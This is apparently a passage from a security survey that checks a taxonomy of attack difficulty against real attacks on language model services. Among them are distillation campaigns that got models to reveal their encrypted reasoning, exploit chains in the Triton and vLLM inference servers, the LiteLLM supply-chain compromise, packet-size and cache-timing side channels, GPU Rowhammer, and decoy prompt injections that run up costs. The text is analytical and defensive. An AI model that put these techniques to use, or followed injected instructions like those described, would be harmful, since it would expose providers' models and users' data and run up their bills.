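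Current campaigns often target the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. An imitator can learn more from these reasoning traces than from the answer alone, because they show how to reach a solution. Providers therefore summarise or hide them. Some give the customer's software an encrypted copy, which it returns with the next request so that the model can continue its work.

Attackers took encrypted copies of a model's reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to reveal it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The service decrypted the text for them, so they did not have to break the encryption. Independent researchers showed that a provider's weaker model would write out the reasoning of its stronger one. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July 2026, and could not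 repeat the attacks after the providers had acknowledged their report.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers have accused several companies of distillation on a large scale. In February, Google said a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*). The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

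In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made new accusations against seven companies and gave totals for five. All the totals are Anthropic's own, and the daily averages are those totals divided by the number of days in each period.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
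| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals don't measure how much training data the companies obtained. Anthropic says that over one ten-day period Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, so part of that traffic wasn't only for collecting training data.

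Accounts matter because a provider can limit or ban any one of them. Lawfare reports an earlier accusation against Alibaba involving 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy human customer could match. (The period overlaps with the later one in the table, so the two totals can't be added.) Anthropic says Alibaba's activity peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account, which is much easier to notice.

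OpenAI's accusation concerns a smaller campaign. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the first activity to early July. Tom's Hardware reports 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI described these requests as "not necessarily successful". OpenAI linked a core group of the operators to Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of this.

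Outsiders can't check most of this because the underlying records are private. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also competes with the companies it accuses and cites distillation when arguing for restrictions on chip exports to China. Moonshot denied in July creating its Kimi K3 model through distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that three US agencies have issued a warning and that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds.

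On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave an early estimate that new defences had cut how much data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that, according to Anthropic, the defences wrongly flag less than 0.1 per cent of traffic. The estimated reduction can't account for harvesting that Anthropic fails to detect.

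Attackers can also move to another provider. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays claims from anonymous sources that Anthropic's restrictions pushed the two companies towards OpenAI. It notes that nobody has independently published logs, account records or training data to support those claims.

### Skill, accounts and money

The high grade for model theft fits some of this activity. Anthropic describes one company that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find which would expose Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Training a competitive model on the results also takes expertise.

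Basic distillation counts as medium sophistication in the taxonomy because collecting a model's answers and fine-tuning another model on them takes several steps but no very specialised technique. A company may not need to query the target model. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and used Claude to write its distillation pipeline.

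A large distillation campaign needs money and a steady supply of accounts. At an assumed price of one cent per exchange, 151 million exchanges would cost about 1.5 million dollars. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues spent less than 20 dollars on an attack that required a precise understanding of how a model computes its output. One change to the interface could stop an attacker with their skills, while a distiller with thousands of accounts can keep asking ordinary questions. The taxonomy's three ratings do not record this difference in resources.

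## Attacks on software, accounts and the supply chain

A language model runs on ordinary software, and an attacker who breaks that software doesn't have to trick the model. Most of the weaknesses, such as a program that runs text it should only display or a password left in a public file, are older than language models. Zahid and colleagues list seven such attacks. They grade remote code execution medium and the other six high: server-side request forgery, two kinds of sandbox attack, access control attacks, supply chain attacks and ransomware.

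### Running code on someone else's machine

In remote code execution, an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's computer. They can do this through a model's output if an application runs code that the model writes. For example, a university might offer an assistant that answers questions about spreadsheets. For each question, the model writes a short program and the application runs it. A user could instead ask for a program that reads other people's files. If the application runs whatever the model writes and has wide access to the server, the user gains that access too. An attacker could also hide the request in a spreadsheet that someone else opens, which would be an indirect prompt injection.

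The flaw is in the application, which treats the model's output as trusted code. A model that refuses suspicious requests makes the attack harder, but the developer can address the flaw by running the code in isolation or by letting the model choose only from a fixed list of operations.

Zahid and colleagues describe only this route. They write that the attacker needs to know about prompts, shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and how the model interacts with other software, and that the attack takes multiple steps. Their medium grade seems about right for an application that checks the output before running it. Without checks, one plain request might be enough, and they define a single-step attack as low.

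The other route is a programming error in the software on the inference server. The model's training and refusals make no difference here.

### Triton and a leaked name

Triton Inference Server is NVIDIA's open-source software for running models built with different programming frameworks. It passes each request to a backend, a component that runs models from a particular framework. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws that Wiz, a cloud security company, found in the Python backend, which several other backends also use. An attacker needed network access to the server but not an account.

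Triton's Python backend has two processes that exchange data through shared memory, a region of the computer's memory that both can read and change. The region has a unique name, which outsiders should not know. The researchers found that a very large request could make Triton send the user an error message containing the full name.

Triton also lets a customer's program specify a shared memory region for its inputs and outputs, to avoid sending large amounts of data over the network. Triton did not check whether the region belonged to the customer. An attacker could therefore supply the leaked name, then use normal requests to read and overwrite the backend's private memory. This memory held control information as well as data, and corrupting it could let the attacker take over the server. Wiz did not publish the details of this last step.

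A successful attacker could have copied the models, read users' data, altered the answers or used the server to attack other machines on the network. Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix on 4 August. Operators had to upgrade both Triton and its Python backend to version 25.07.

They soon needed a newer version. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists another remote code execution flaw in the same backend. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 25.08 and announced it in its September bulletin.

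In MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), the public record for one of the three flaws in the chain, NVIDIA scored the severity at 8.1 out of 10 and rated the attack complexity as high. On 6 August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation and classed the attack as not automatable. That was only two days after the announcement, so the lack of recorded exploitation is weak evidence about what attackers did later.

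### vLLM and a video link

vLLM is another open-source inference server. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* reports that developers download it more than 3 million times a month. The headline overstates what this figure can show, because one organisation may download the same package many times, and the attack required a model that accepts video.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an advisory first published on 2 February, describes a chain of flaws that also starts with an error message. When someone sent vLLM an invalid image, the error it returned included a memory address. Operating systems normally place a program's data at random addresses, so an attacker who finds a memory bug can't predict where anything is. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-22778*, the leaked address reduced the possibilities from 4 billion to about 8.

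The attacker could then send a link to a malicious video, which vLLM would fetch and pass to OpenCV and FFmpeg, two widely used libraries for processing images and video. An error in their decoder for JPEG 2000 images let data from the file overflow the memory set aside for it, which could give the attacker control of the server. The attack thus combined a leak in vLLM with a flaw in third-party software.

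The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until the developers fixed it in 0.14.1. GitLab notes that vLLM has no authentication by default, and that the attack was possible even if the operator had set up an API key. In *CVE-2026-22778*, Red Hat rated the flaw critical because an outsider could take full control of the system without any action by a user.

The two chains are similar, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) gives the vLLM flaw a severity of 9.8, well above NVIDIA's 8.1 for Triton. Both scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and the ratings behind them differ in only one factor. NVIDIA rated the attack complexity high, while the vLLM entry has it as low. With the other factors fixed, the score is

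$$5.87+8.22\times0.85^{3}\times c,$$

rounded up to one decimal place. The 5.87 represents the most serious impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each 0.85 reflects a condition that makes the attack easier: the attacker can work over a network, without an account and without a user's help. The value of *c* is 0.44 for high complexity and 0.77 for low, which gives 8.1 and 9.8.

The difference in complexity ratings is hard to justify. In CVSS, high complexity means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The Triton attacker could get the missing name by sending a request, while the vLLM attacker still had to guess among about eight addresses. Two assessors can disagree on difficulty even when they use a detailed scoring system with published definitions.

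The taxonomy's medium grade doesn't fit either chain well. Discovering the chains took specialised knowledge of how programs manage memory, which the taxonomy grades as high. But an attacker who already has a working exploit only has to find an unpatched server and run it, which is closer to low. For attackers who didn't discover the chains themselves, the difficulty depends mostly on whether someone has released a working exploit and how quickly operators install the fix.

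### Requests from inside the network

In server-side request forgery, the attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly. Organisations often protect internal databases and administration pages poorly because outsiders can't reach them. But a server inside the network often can reach them, and many language model applications fetch web pages or pictures for their users. If a user supplies the address of an internal page, the application might retrieve it and have the model summarise it. Cloud machines can often request temporary passwords from an internal service, so an attacker who obtains these passwords through a forged request may gain access to much more.

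The vLLM attack also relied on a server fetching a link supplied by a stranger, but the danger came from the file rather than the request's destination. Blocking internal addresses would prevent many forged requests but would not have stopped the malicious video, because it could be on any public site. Allowing only approved sites would make both attacks harder, though an approved site may forward requests elsewhere, as one of Microsoft's services did in EchoLeak.

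Zahid and colleagues use the name request forgery for token-length eavesdropping, which is a side channel. Their separate list of attack vectors is closer to the usual meaning of the term, since it includes requests for access to internal services. The mistake may have come from the study they cite, which is about that kind of eavesdropping and is still in the reference list of the 2026 journal version.

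The high grade therefore fits a different attack, since request forgery doesn't require the traffic-analysis skill cited to justify the grade. If an application fetches any address a user types, the attack takes one step and should be graded low. Medium would suit cases where the attacker first has to find a useful internal address or get past a filter.

### Getting out of the sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. It is meant to limit the damage if an application runs harmful code written by a model, or if an attacker takes over an inference server. A common type is the container, which packages a program with the files it needs but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. In a sandbox escape, the attacker breaks out of the container and reaches the host or other containers. On a machine shared by several customers, this could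 expose other customers' models and data.

Containers that run models are harder to isolate because they usually need access to a graphics processor. The software that provides this access sits on the boundary between the container and the host, so an error in it can let code in the container reach the host. Wiz had disclosed two container escapes in NVIDIA's software before the Triton flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* reports that the Triton announcement came two weeks after researchers had identified a vulnerability in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects containers to graphics processors.

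Zahid and colleagues distinguish between environmental segregation attacks, which break through the boundary to the operating system or to other containers, and system-level interaction attacks, which exploit the model's direct access to system processes, hardware or shell commands. They give both the highest rating for skills, knowledge and ease of exploitation. These ratings are reasonable for an attacker who has to find a new flaw in container software, but a customer who rents space on a shared machine has a head start because they are already inside a container.

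The high grade is less convincing for system-level interaction. Zahid and colleagues list passwords, plug-in permissions and misconfigurations among the vectors for sandbox attacks. If an operator gives an agent a password for the main student database, an attacker who can influence the agent's instructions may be able to read the records without escaping the sandbox. The difficulty depends on how well the agent resists prompt injection. The operator can limit the damage by giving the agent access only to the records it needs.

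### Keys and default settings

Most model providers identify a customer by an API key, a secret string that the customer's software sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use the account. Developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and a thief can search public code for them automatically. The thief can then run up the owner's bill or sell access to other people. If the key also gives access to stored files or fine-tuned models, the thief may be able to copy them.

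A stolen key is hard to detect because the requests look legitimate. The provider may notice a sudden increase in traffic or a new location, but a careful thief can avoid both. Owners can cancel a key as soon as they discover the theft. They can also limit the loss in advance by setting a spending cap, replacing keys regularly and giving each key only the permissions it needs.

Zahid and colleagues rate access control attacks as high in sophistication, arguing that the attacker has to understand the interface, the network and its authentication system, or know how to write effective prompts. Yet their list of vectors includes default configurations, which can make an attack very easy. Anyone who finds an unprotected vLLM server on the internet can use its model without breaking in. Copying a key from a public file also takes one step and little expertise, so both attacks should be rated low.

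The high grade would suit an attack on a well-configured system that requires several forms of identification. But the difficulty then comes from the victim's precautions, so two universities with the same chatbot could need different grades. Social engineering, which Zahid and colleagues also list, similarly varies in difficulty, since persuading an employee to reveal a password may take one email or months of preparation.

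### A false update to LiteLLM

A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software, data or services they have chosen to use. LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets applications call models from different companies through one interface. A machine that runs it may hold API keys for several model providers, which makes the package an attractive target.

The attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a tool maintained by Aqua Security that developers use to scan their software for known flaws. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* quotes a report that an automated program exploited a flaw in Trivy's development process on 28 February 2026 and stole an access token. Aqua repaired the visible damage but left some of the attacker's access in place. Three weeks later, a group called TeamPCP used that access to begin a series of thefts.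 Within five days the group had spread to five software distribution systems, using credentials stolen from each victim to reach the next.

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in the automated process that tested and released their package. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, repeats the developers' conclusion that the compromise probably came through Trivy. The attackers had obtained a token that let them publish new versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages.

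Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* reports that on 24 March the attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The later version included a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malicious code could run even if no program was using LiteLLM. According to UpGuard's *litellm.ai data breach* (2026), the code collected cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, and other secrets.

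Because of a mistake by the attackers, the malicious code kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch. The crash helped researchers there discover the compromise at 11:48. The attackers then used automated accounts to flood the public GitHub discussion of the incident, and closed the discussion through a maintainer's account they had taken over.

LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Forty minutes after the second upload would be 11:32, which is earlier than the discovery time Integrity360 gives. Both accounts could be correct if PyPI acted before FutureSearch had identified the problem, but the packages may also have been available for longer. Even a short period matters because many organisations automatically install the latest version of a package without anyone checking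 it.

Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made container) were not affected, because its developers had specified exact versions of the packages to install. After the attack, the developers paused new releases, checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of compromise in them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the developers published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March, using a rebuilt release process with isolated environments and stricter checks. Victims still had to replace their stolen keys, because removing the package doesn't stop a thief from using a copied key.

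The developers also published checksums for the versions they had verified. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file changes. Users can compare the published checksum with that of their own copy. This would not have protected someone who installed the malicious update when it first appeared, because the attackers published it through the official channel and nobody yet had a reason to distrust it.

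The campaign required planning and persistence, and the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) called the attack sophisticated. But with a stolen token, publishing the false update was no harder than publishing a real one, and an error by the attackers crashed a victim's machine. The attack's sophistication would be medium under the preprint's definitions, but high under the revised ones because the attack took several coordinated steps.

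### Malicious model files

Model files can also carry malicious code. Some developers save models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions that a program follows to rebuild the data when it loads the file. An attacker can add commands to these instructions, and the victim's computer may run them before anyone prompts the model. Poisoned weights, by contrast, change the model's behaviour and don't require malicious code in the file.

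Developers can avoid this problem by using a format such as safetensors, which stores the weights without any executable code. They still need to trust the program that loads the file, and they can't tell from the format whether the weights contain a backdoor.

Uploading a malicious file to a public repository requires an account and modest programming knowledge. Getting many people to download it is harder. The attacker might give the file a name similar to a popular model's, or steal the account of a trusted publisher.

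### Ransomware

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment for the key. They may enter through a stolen password, a misleading email or a server with a known flaw. They try to reach other machines and disable the backups so that the victim can't restore the files. Many also copy the data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model can download the weights again, but without backups it may be unable to replace its fine-tuned models, training data and document collections. A university that uses a model hosted by another company has no weights to lose, but criminals could still encrypt the application and the course documents it searches. Regularly tested offline backups offer protection in both cases.

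Zahid and colleagues rate the sophistication of ransomware as high and write that attackers need advanced knowledge of the model's architecture, its interfaces and cryptography. Understanding the hosting environment helps an attacker find the important files, but knowledge of the architecture seems unnecessary because encryption software works the same way on model weights as on any other file.

They also acknowledge that criminals can use ransomware-as-a-service, in which a developer supplies the ransomware to other criminals. This greatly reduces the skill an attacker needs. To show its effect on risk, they use DREAD, a risk score that averages five ratings: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Their original ratings for ransomware are 10, 5, 5, 10 and 5, which average 7. They claim that raising reproducibility to 10 would increase the score to 9.5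 and make the risk critical, but the correct average is

$$\frac{10+10+5+10+5}{5}=8,$$

which is still in their high category. Their conclusion would hold if they also raised exploitability to 10, the rating they assign when an attacker can use available tools. The average would then be 9, the same as for the four attacks they class as critical.

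## Attacks on traffic, hardware and capacity

A language model service can leak information even when its software has no flaws and its encryption is unbroken. Providers stream answers, cache computation for reuse, and let customers share chips. These practices save time and money but give an attacker something to observe or disturb. Which attacks are possible depends largely on the attacker's position.

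| Weak point | Where the attacker must be | What the attacker can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Streamed answers | On the network between the user and the service | Learn the topic and sometimes the wording |
| Shared prompt cache | A customer of the same service or gateway | Learn whether someone recently sent a particular text |
| Shared accelerator memory | Running a program on the same card | Corrupt data, crash the card or take over the machine |
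| Power consumption | Near the hardware, or able to read its power sensors | Get clues about data, parameters or architecture |
| Limited capacity | Able to send requests or edit text the model retrieves | Slow the service or run up its bill |

### The sizes of encrypted packets

The encryption that protects web traffic hides the content of a message but not its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak* that the encrypted text is as long as the original plus a constant. If a service sends each token separately, an eavesdropper can subtract the constant to find each token's length. With a constant of 100 bytes, for example, packets of 104, 105 and 103 bytes would contain tokens of 4, 5 and 3 characters.

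Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky showed in 2024 that these lengths could be enough to reconstruct parts of an answer. They trained a language model to propose sentences that fit a sequence of token lengths. Cloudflare responded by adding a string of random length to each streamed token. (This is the attack that Zahid and colleagues list as server-side request forgery.)

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried to identify the topic of a conversation instead. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version to 28 models 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, then trained three types of classifier to pick out the conversations about money laundering. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question that were not used in training.

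McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 per cent for a perfect classifier. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The best classifier scored at least 98 per cent on 13 of the 28 models, according to the paper's table, although its text gives the number as 17. The lowest score was 71.2 per cent, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. On Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100 per cent with sizes alone and 64.3 per cent with timing alone.

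Nearly half of these conversations were about money laundering, whereas on a real network the topic would be rare. If there are 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic, a classifier with recall *r* and false alarm rate *f* has a precision of

$$\frac{r}{r+10{,}000f}.$$

McDonald and Bar Or project 100 per cent precision at 20 per cent recall for 17 models. For four of these models, projected precision drops to 10.5 per cent at 50 per cent recall. A single false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of the total, would produce that figure. The perfect scores therefore probably mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of roughly this size, which is too small to predict its precision across millions of conversations. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading these projections conservatively.

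They tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was among the models that the defences protected least.

| Defence | Score without it (%) | Score with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each token | 97.5 | 92.9 |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1 | 93.3 |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models tested. Fake packets keep the answer flowing at its normal speed but double or triple the traffic.

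OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or did not respond. Microsoft says in its blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025) that its fix reduces the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. It advises worried users to avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN or turn off streaming.

Timing can reveal more when a provider uses speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Correct guesses produce a burst of tokens and wrong ones cause a delay, so the timing depends on the text. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the results of an experiment in which an eavesdropper had to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Random guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time. The attack was right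 77.6 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding, when the model's answers had little randomness. With more randomness, the range was 24 to 99.6 per cent.

Zahid and colleagues grade timing attacks low because the attacker can measure response times with existing tools and basic information about the API. But an eavesdropper also needs access to the victim's traffic, which an internet provider or Wi-Fi operator already has but a stranger in another country usually doesn't. The eavesdropper must then collect sample conversations from the same model and train a classifier for each topic of interest. This work would rate at least medium in the taxonomy, although McDonald and Bar Or have published their code, which reduces the skill required.

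### What a fast answer reveals

Before a model can produce its first token, it has to process the whole prompt. For each token in the prompt, it calculates numbers called keys and values, which it needs when processing later tokens. Many prompts start with the same text, so providers often store these numbers and reuse them when a new prompt has the same opening, which makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner. If customers share this cache, a quick first token suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

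In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95 per cent from another. They compared response times for the second prompt with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each kind and a very strict statistical test. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into numerical representations for search. Its chat model, GPT-4o mini, shared the cache only within an organisation, as described in OpenAI's documentation.

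At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the problem. A separate cache for each user prevents this leak and keeps much of the benefit, since different users rarely send long prompts with the same opening. A provider can also delay cached answers so that they take as long as uncached ones. This still saves computation, but customers no longer get faster answers.

A gateway can undo a provider's precautions against sharing caches between customers. OpenRouter gives customers access to many providers through one interface and normally uses its own account with each provider. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. It found that none of them shared a cache between accounts when accessed directly. Through OpenRouter, all three showed some sharing between different customers, because the providers treated those customers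 as one organisation. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

Fahey's measurements for Fireworks can show how an attacker would use the delay. Through OpenRouter, the first token took 428 milliseconds on average for a new prompt and 386 for a cached one. Suppose that both sets of times follow a bell curve with an assumed standard deviation of *σ* milliseconds, and that the attacker treats any response faster than a threshold *τ* as cached. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the error rates are

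$$\text{false alarms}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-428}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \text{missed hits}=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-386}{\sigma}\right).$$

| Assumed spread *σ* | Threshold *τ* | New prompts mistaken for cached | Cached prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 407 ms | 24% | 24% |
| 30 ms | 358 ms | 1% | 82% |
| 10 ms | 407 ms | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The stricter threshold avoids most false alarms, but it may still be of little use to an attacker with many candidates to check. If one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, fewer than 2 per cent of the attacker's positive results will be correct.

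Averaging nine independent measurements would reduce the spread from 30 to 10 milliseconds and the error rates to 1.8 per cent. But the attacker can't easily take independent measurements, because the first test puts the prompt in the cache and makes later tests fast whether or not anyone else has sent it.

This problem also makes it hard to reconstruct an unknown prompt one token at a time. The attacker would have to test many candidates for each token and identify the right one every time, since one mistake prevents all later matches. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional cached token and did not achieve a practical extraction. Fahey nonetheless cites their work as showing that extraction is feasible. Filling a gap in a known template, such as a form that contains a patient's name and diagnosis, may be easier.

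Short prompts are harder to detect because caching them saves little time. Gu and colleagues' detection was fairly stable above about 1,000 tokens but approached random guessing as prompts became very short. The attacker must also match the text from the beginning, so in many applications they must first recover the system prompt.

On some services, attackers don't need to measure time, because a field in the response shows how many tokens came from the cache. Fahey's timing test did not find a significant difference between Groq customers on OpenRouter, but this field showed that the cache was serving one customer's prompts to another. In a direct test of Groq with a single account, cached prompts took longer on average than new ones (0.77 seconds compared with 0.46). Reading the field takes one request and no statistics, so it fits the low grade for timing attacks better than timing does.

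### Flipping bits in a graphics card

Customers of a cloud service sometimes take turns on the same graphics card, with their data in the same memory. Each bit in this memory is stored as a tiny electrical charge, and the charges are arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly and very rapidly can flip bits in the next row, an effect known as Rowhammer. The memory refreshes its charges many times a second, so the attacker has to flip a bit between two refreshes.

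In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they attacked on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They used many parallel threads to activate rows about 500,000 times per refresh period. NVIDIA doesn't disclose which addresses are in neighbouring rows, so they first worked this out by measuring small delays when two addresses competed for the same section of memory.

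One flipped bit can ruin a model if it is in the right place. The models in the experiment stored each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign *s*, an exponent *e* and a fraction *f*:

$$w=(-1)^{s}\times2^{\,e-15}\times(1+f).$$

The highest bit of the exponent adds 16 to *e*, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and can overwhelm the other values in the calculation. Lin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 per cent by flipping a single bit. They did not test a language model, which may respond differently.

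Lin and colleagues assumed that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the card can repair a single error. It stopped the 2025 attack, and NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence, but it slows the card and uses some of its memory.

A stronger attack has since overcome it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Earlier attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows, which divert the memory's built-in protection. The new attack activates the rows next to its target far more often than the decoys.

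ECC on these cards can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but it may make a wrong correction when three have flipped. With ECC on, the 2026 attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000. Each error stopped all the programs on the card and made it unusable until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues also gained full control of the machine, partly because the card kept using corrupted data for about ten milliseconds before it shut down. An attacker with that control could read or change other users' data.

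Both attacks require permission to run programs on the card, which a chatbot user doesn't have. A university that reserves a server for its own model is much less exposed than one that rents time on a shared card. The experiments cover only GDDR6 memory, whereas large server cards such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100 use a different type. The taxonomy has no entry for memory faults, but this attack would qualify as high sophistication because it requires specialised skill and detailed knowledge of the hardware.

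### Power consumption

Power analysis requires measurements from the hardware, either from a probe or from a power sensor that software can read. In a busy data centre, a card often works on requests from many users at once, and the attacker has to separate their effects on its power use. The high grade that Zahid and colleagues give power analysis seems fair for a remote service. A small device that runs one model and belongs to the attacker would be an easier target, since the attacker could repeat the same input as often as necessary.

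### Making the model work too hard

A model processes the tokens of a prompt largely in parallel, but it has to generate an answer one token at a time. In a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, each new token also has to be compared with all the earlier ones. With a prompt of *n* tokens and an answer of *m*, the number of comparisons during generation is about

$$nm+\frac{m^{2}}{2}.$$

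If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer grows from 1,000 to 46,000, the number of comparisons increases more than 700-fold. The comparisons are only part of the work, and the rest grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The keys and values of a long answer also occupy memory that other customers' requests could use.

It is easier to cause such long outputs in reasoning models. Providers usually charge for the reasoning that comes before the answer, even if they hide it from the user, so a short, correct answer can be very expensive.

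Kumar and colleagues exploited this in an attack called OverThink (2025). They placed a decoy problem, such as a long logic puzzle, in material that a model would retrieve to answer someone else's question. The model worked on the puzzle as well as the question and used up to 46 times as many tokens. The decoy contains nothing harmful for a filter to detect, and the user may notice only a delay. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues also describe indirect injections that trigger costly tool calls. They found 103 distinct attacks on availability in the research literature, compared with 1,350 jailbreaks. They found no standard benchmark that tests attacks on availability.

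ThinkTrap (Li et al., 2026) is an attack carried out through the attacker's own requests. It searches for short prompts that make a model generate extremely long or endless output, and it needs only black-box access. A few such requests can occupy a server that would easily handle the same number of ordinary questions.

Whether the result is denial of service or denial of wallet depends on how the victim pays for computing. On a university's own server, long answers delay everyone else. If the university pays a provider by the token, the service may keep working while the bill rises. Let *Q* be the number of questions a day, *t* the usual number of output tokens per answer and *P* the price per token. If a share *a* of the questions triggers the attack and uses *k* times as many tokens, the daily bill is

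$$QtP\,\bigl[1+a(k-1)\bigr].$$

A course assistant that answered 20,000 questions a day with 1,000 output tokens each, including reasoning, would cost 200 dollars a day at 10 dollars per million tokens. If one question in ten retrieved a poisoned document and used 46 times as many tokens, the daily bill would rise to 1,100 dollars, or 33,000 dollars over 30 days instead of 6,000. The factor of 46 is the highest that Kumar and colleagues reported, so a typical attack would cost less.

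A limit of 5,000 output tokens per answer would reduce the daily bill to 280 dollars, but it might also cut off answers to difficult questions. Limiting the number of requests helps less. If an attacker with one account can send ten requests a minute and gets 50,000 tokens from each, that account would cost the university 7,200 dollars a day at the same price. A daily token allowance for each user would prevent this, but it would not stop a poisoned document from using up the allowances of many innocent users.

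Denial of wallet, an attack that runs up the bill for using a model, also requires someone other than the attacker to pay. A customer who sends expensive requests through their own paid account mostly harms themselves, so the attack is better suited to free applications, stolen API keys and poisoned documents.

Zahid and colleagues rate both denial of service and denial of wallet as medium in sophistication, arguing that the attacker needs to know about the model's limits, the provider's prices or the security measures in place. This is reasonable for OverThink, where the attacker has to write a suitable decoy and get the application to retrieve it. Repeatedly asking an unprotected free chatbot for the longest possible answer would rate low. ThinkTrap's automated search is closer to high, but once someone has found a prompt that works, anyone can paste it into a chat window until the provider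 blocks it.

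## Other scales of difficulty, and the step from difficulty to risk

A single grade can't describe both how hard it is to find a prompt like ThinkTrap's and how easy it is to copy one. Security engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some of their scales rate the obstacles an attacker must overcome, while others rate the attacker's effort or resources. None of these scales measures risk, which also depends on how much harm an attack would do and how likely anyone is to try it.

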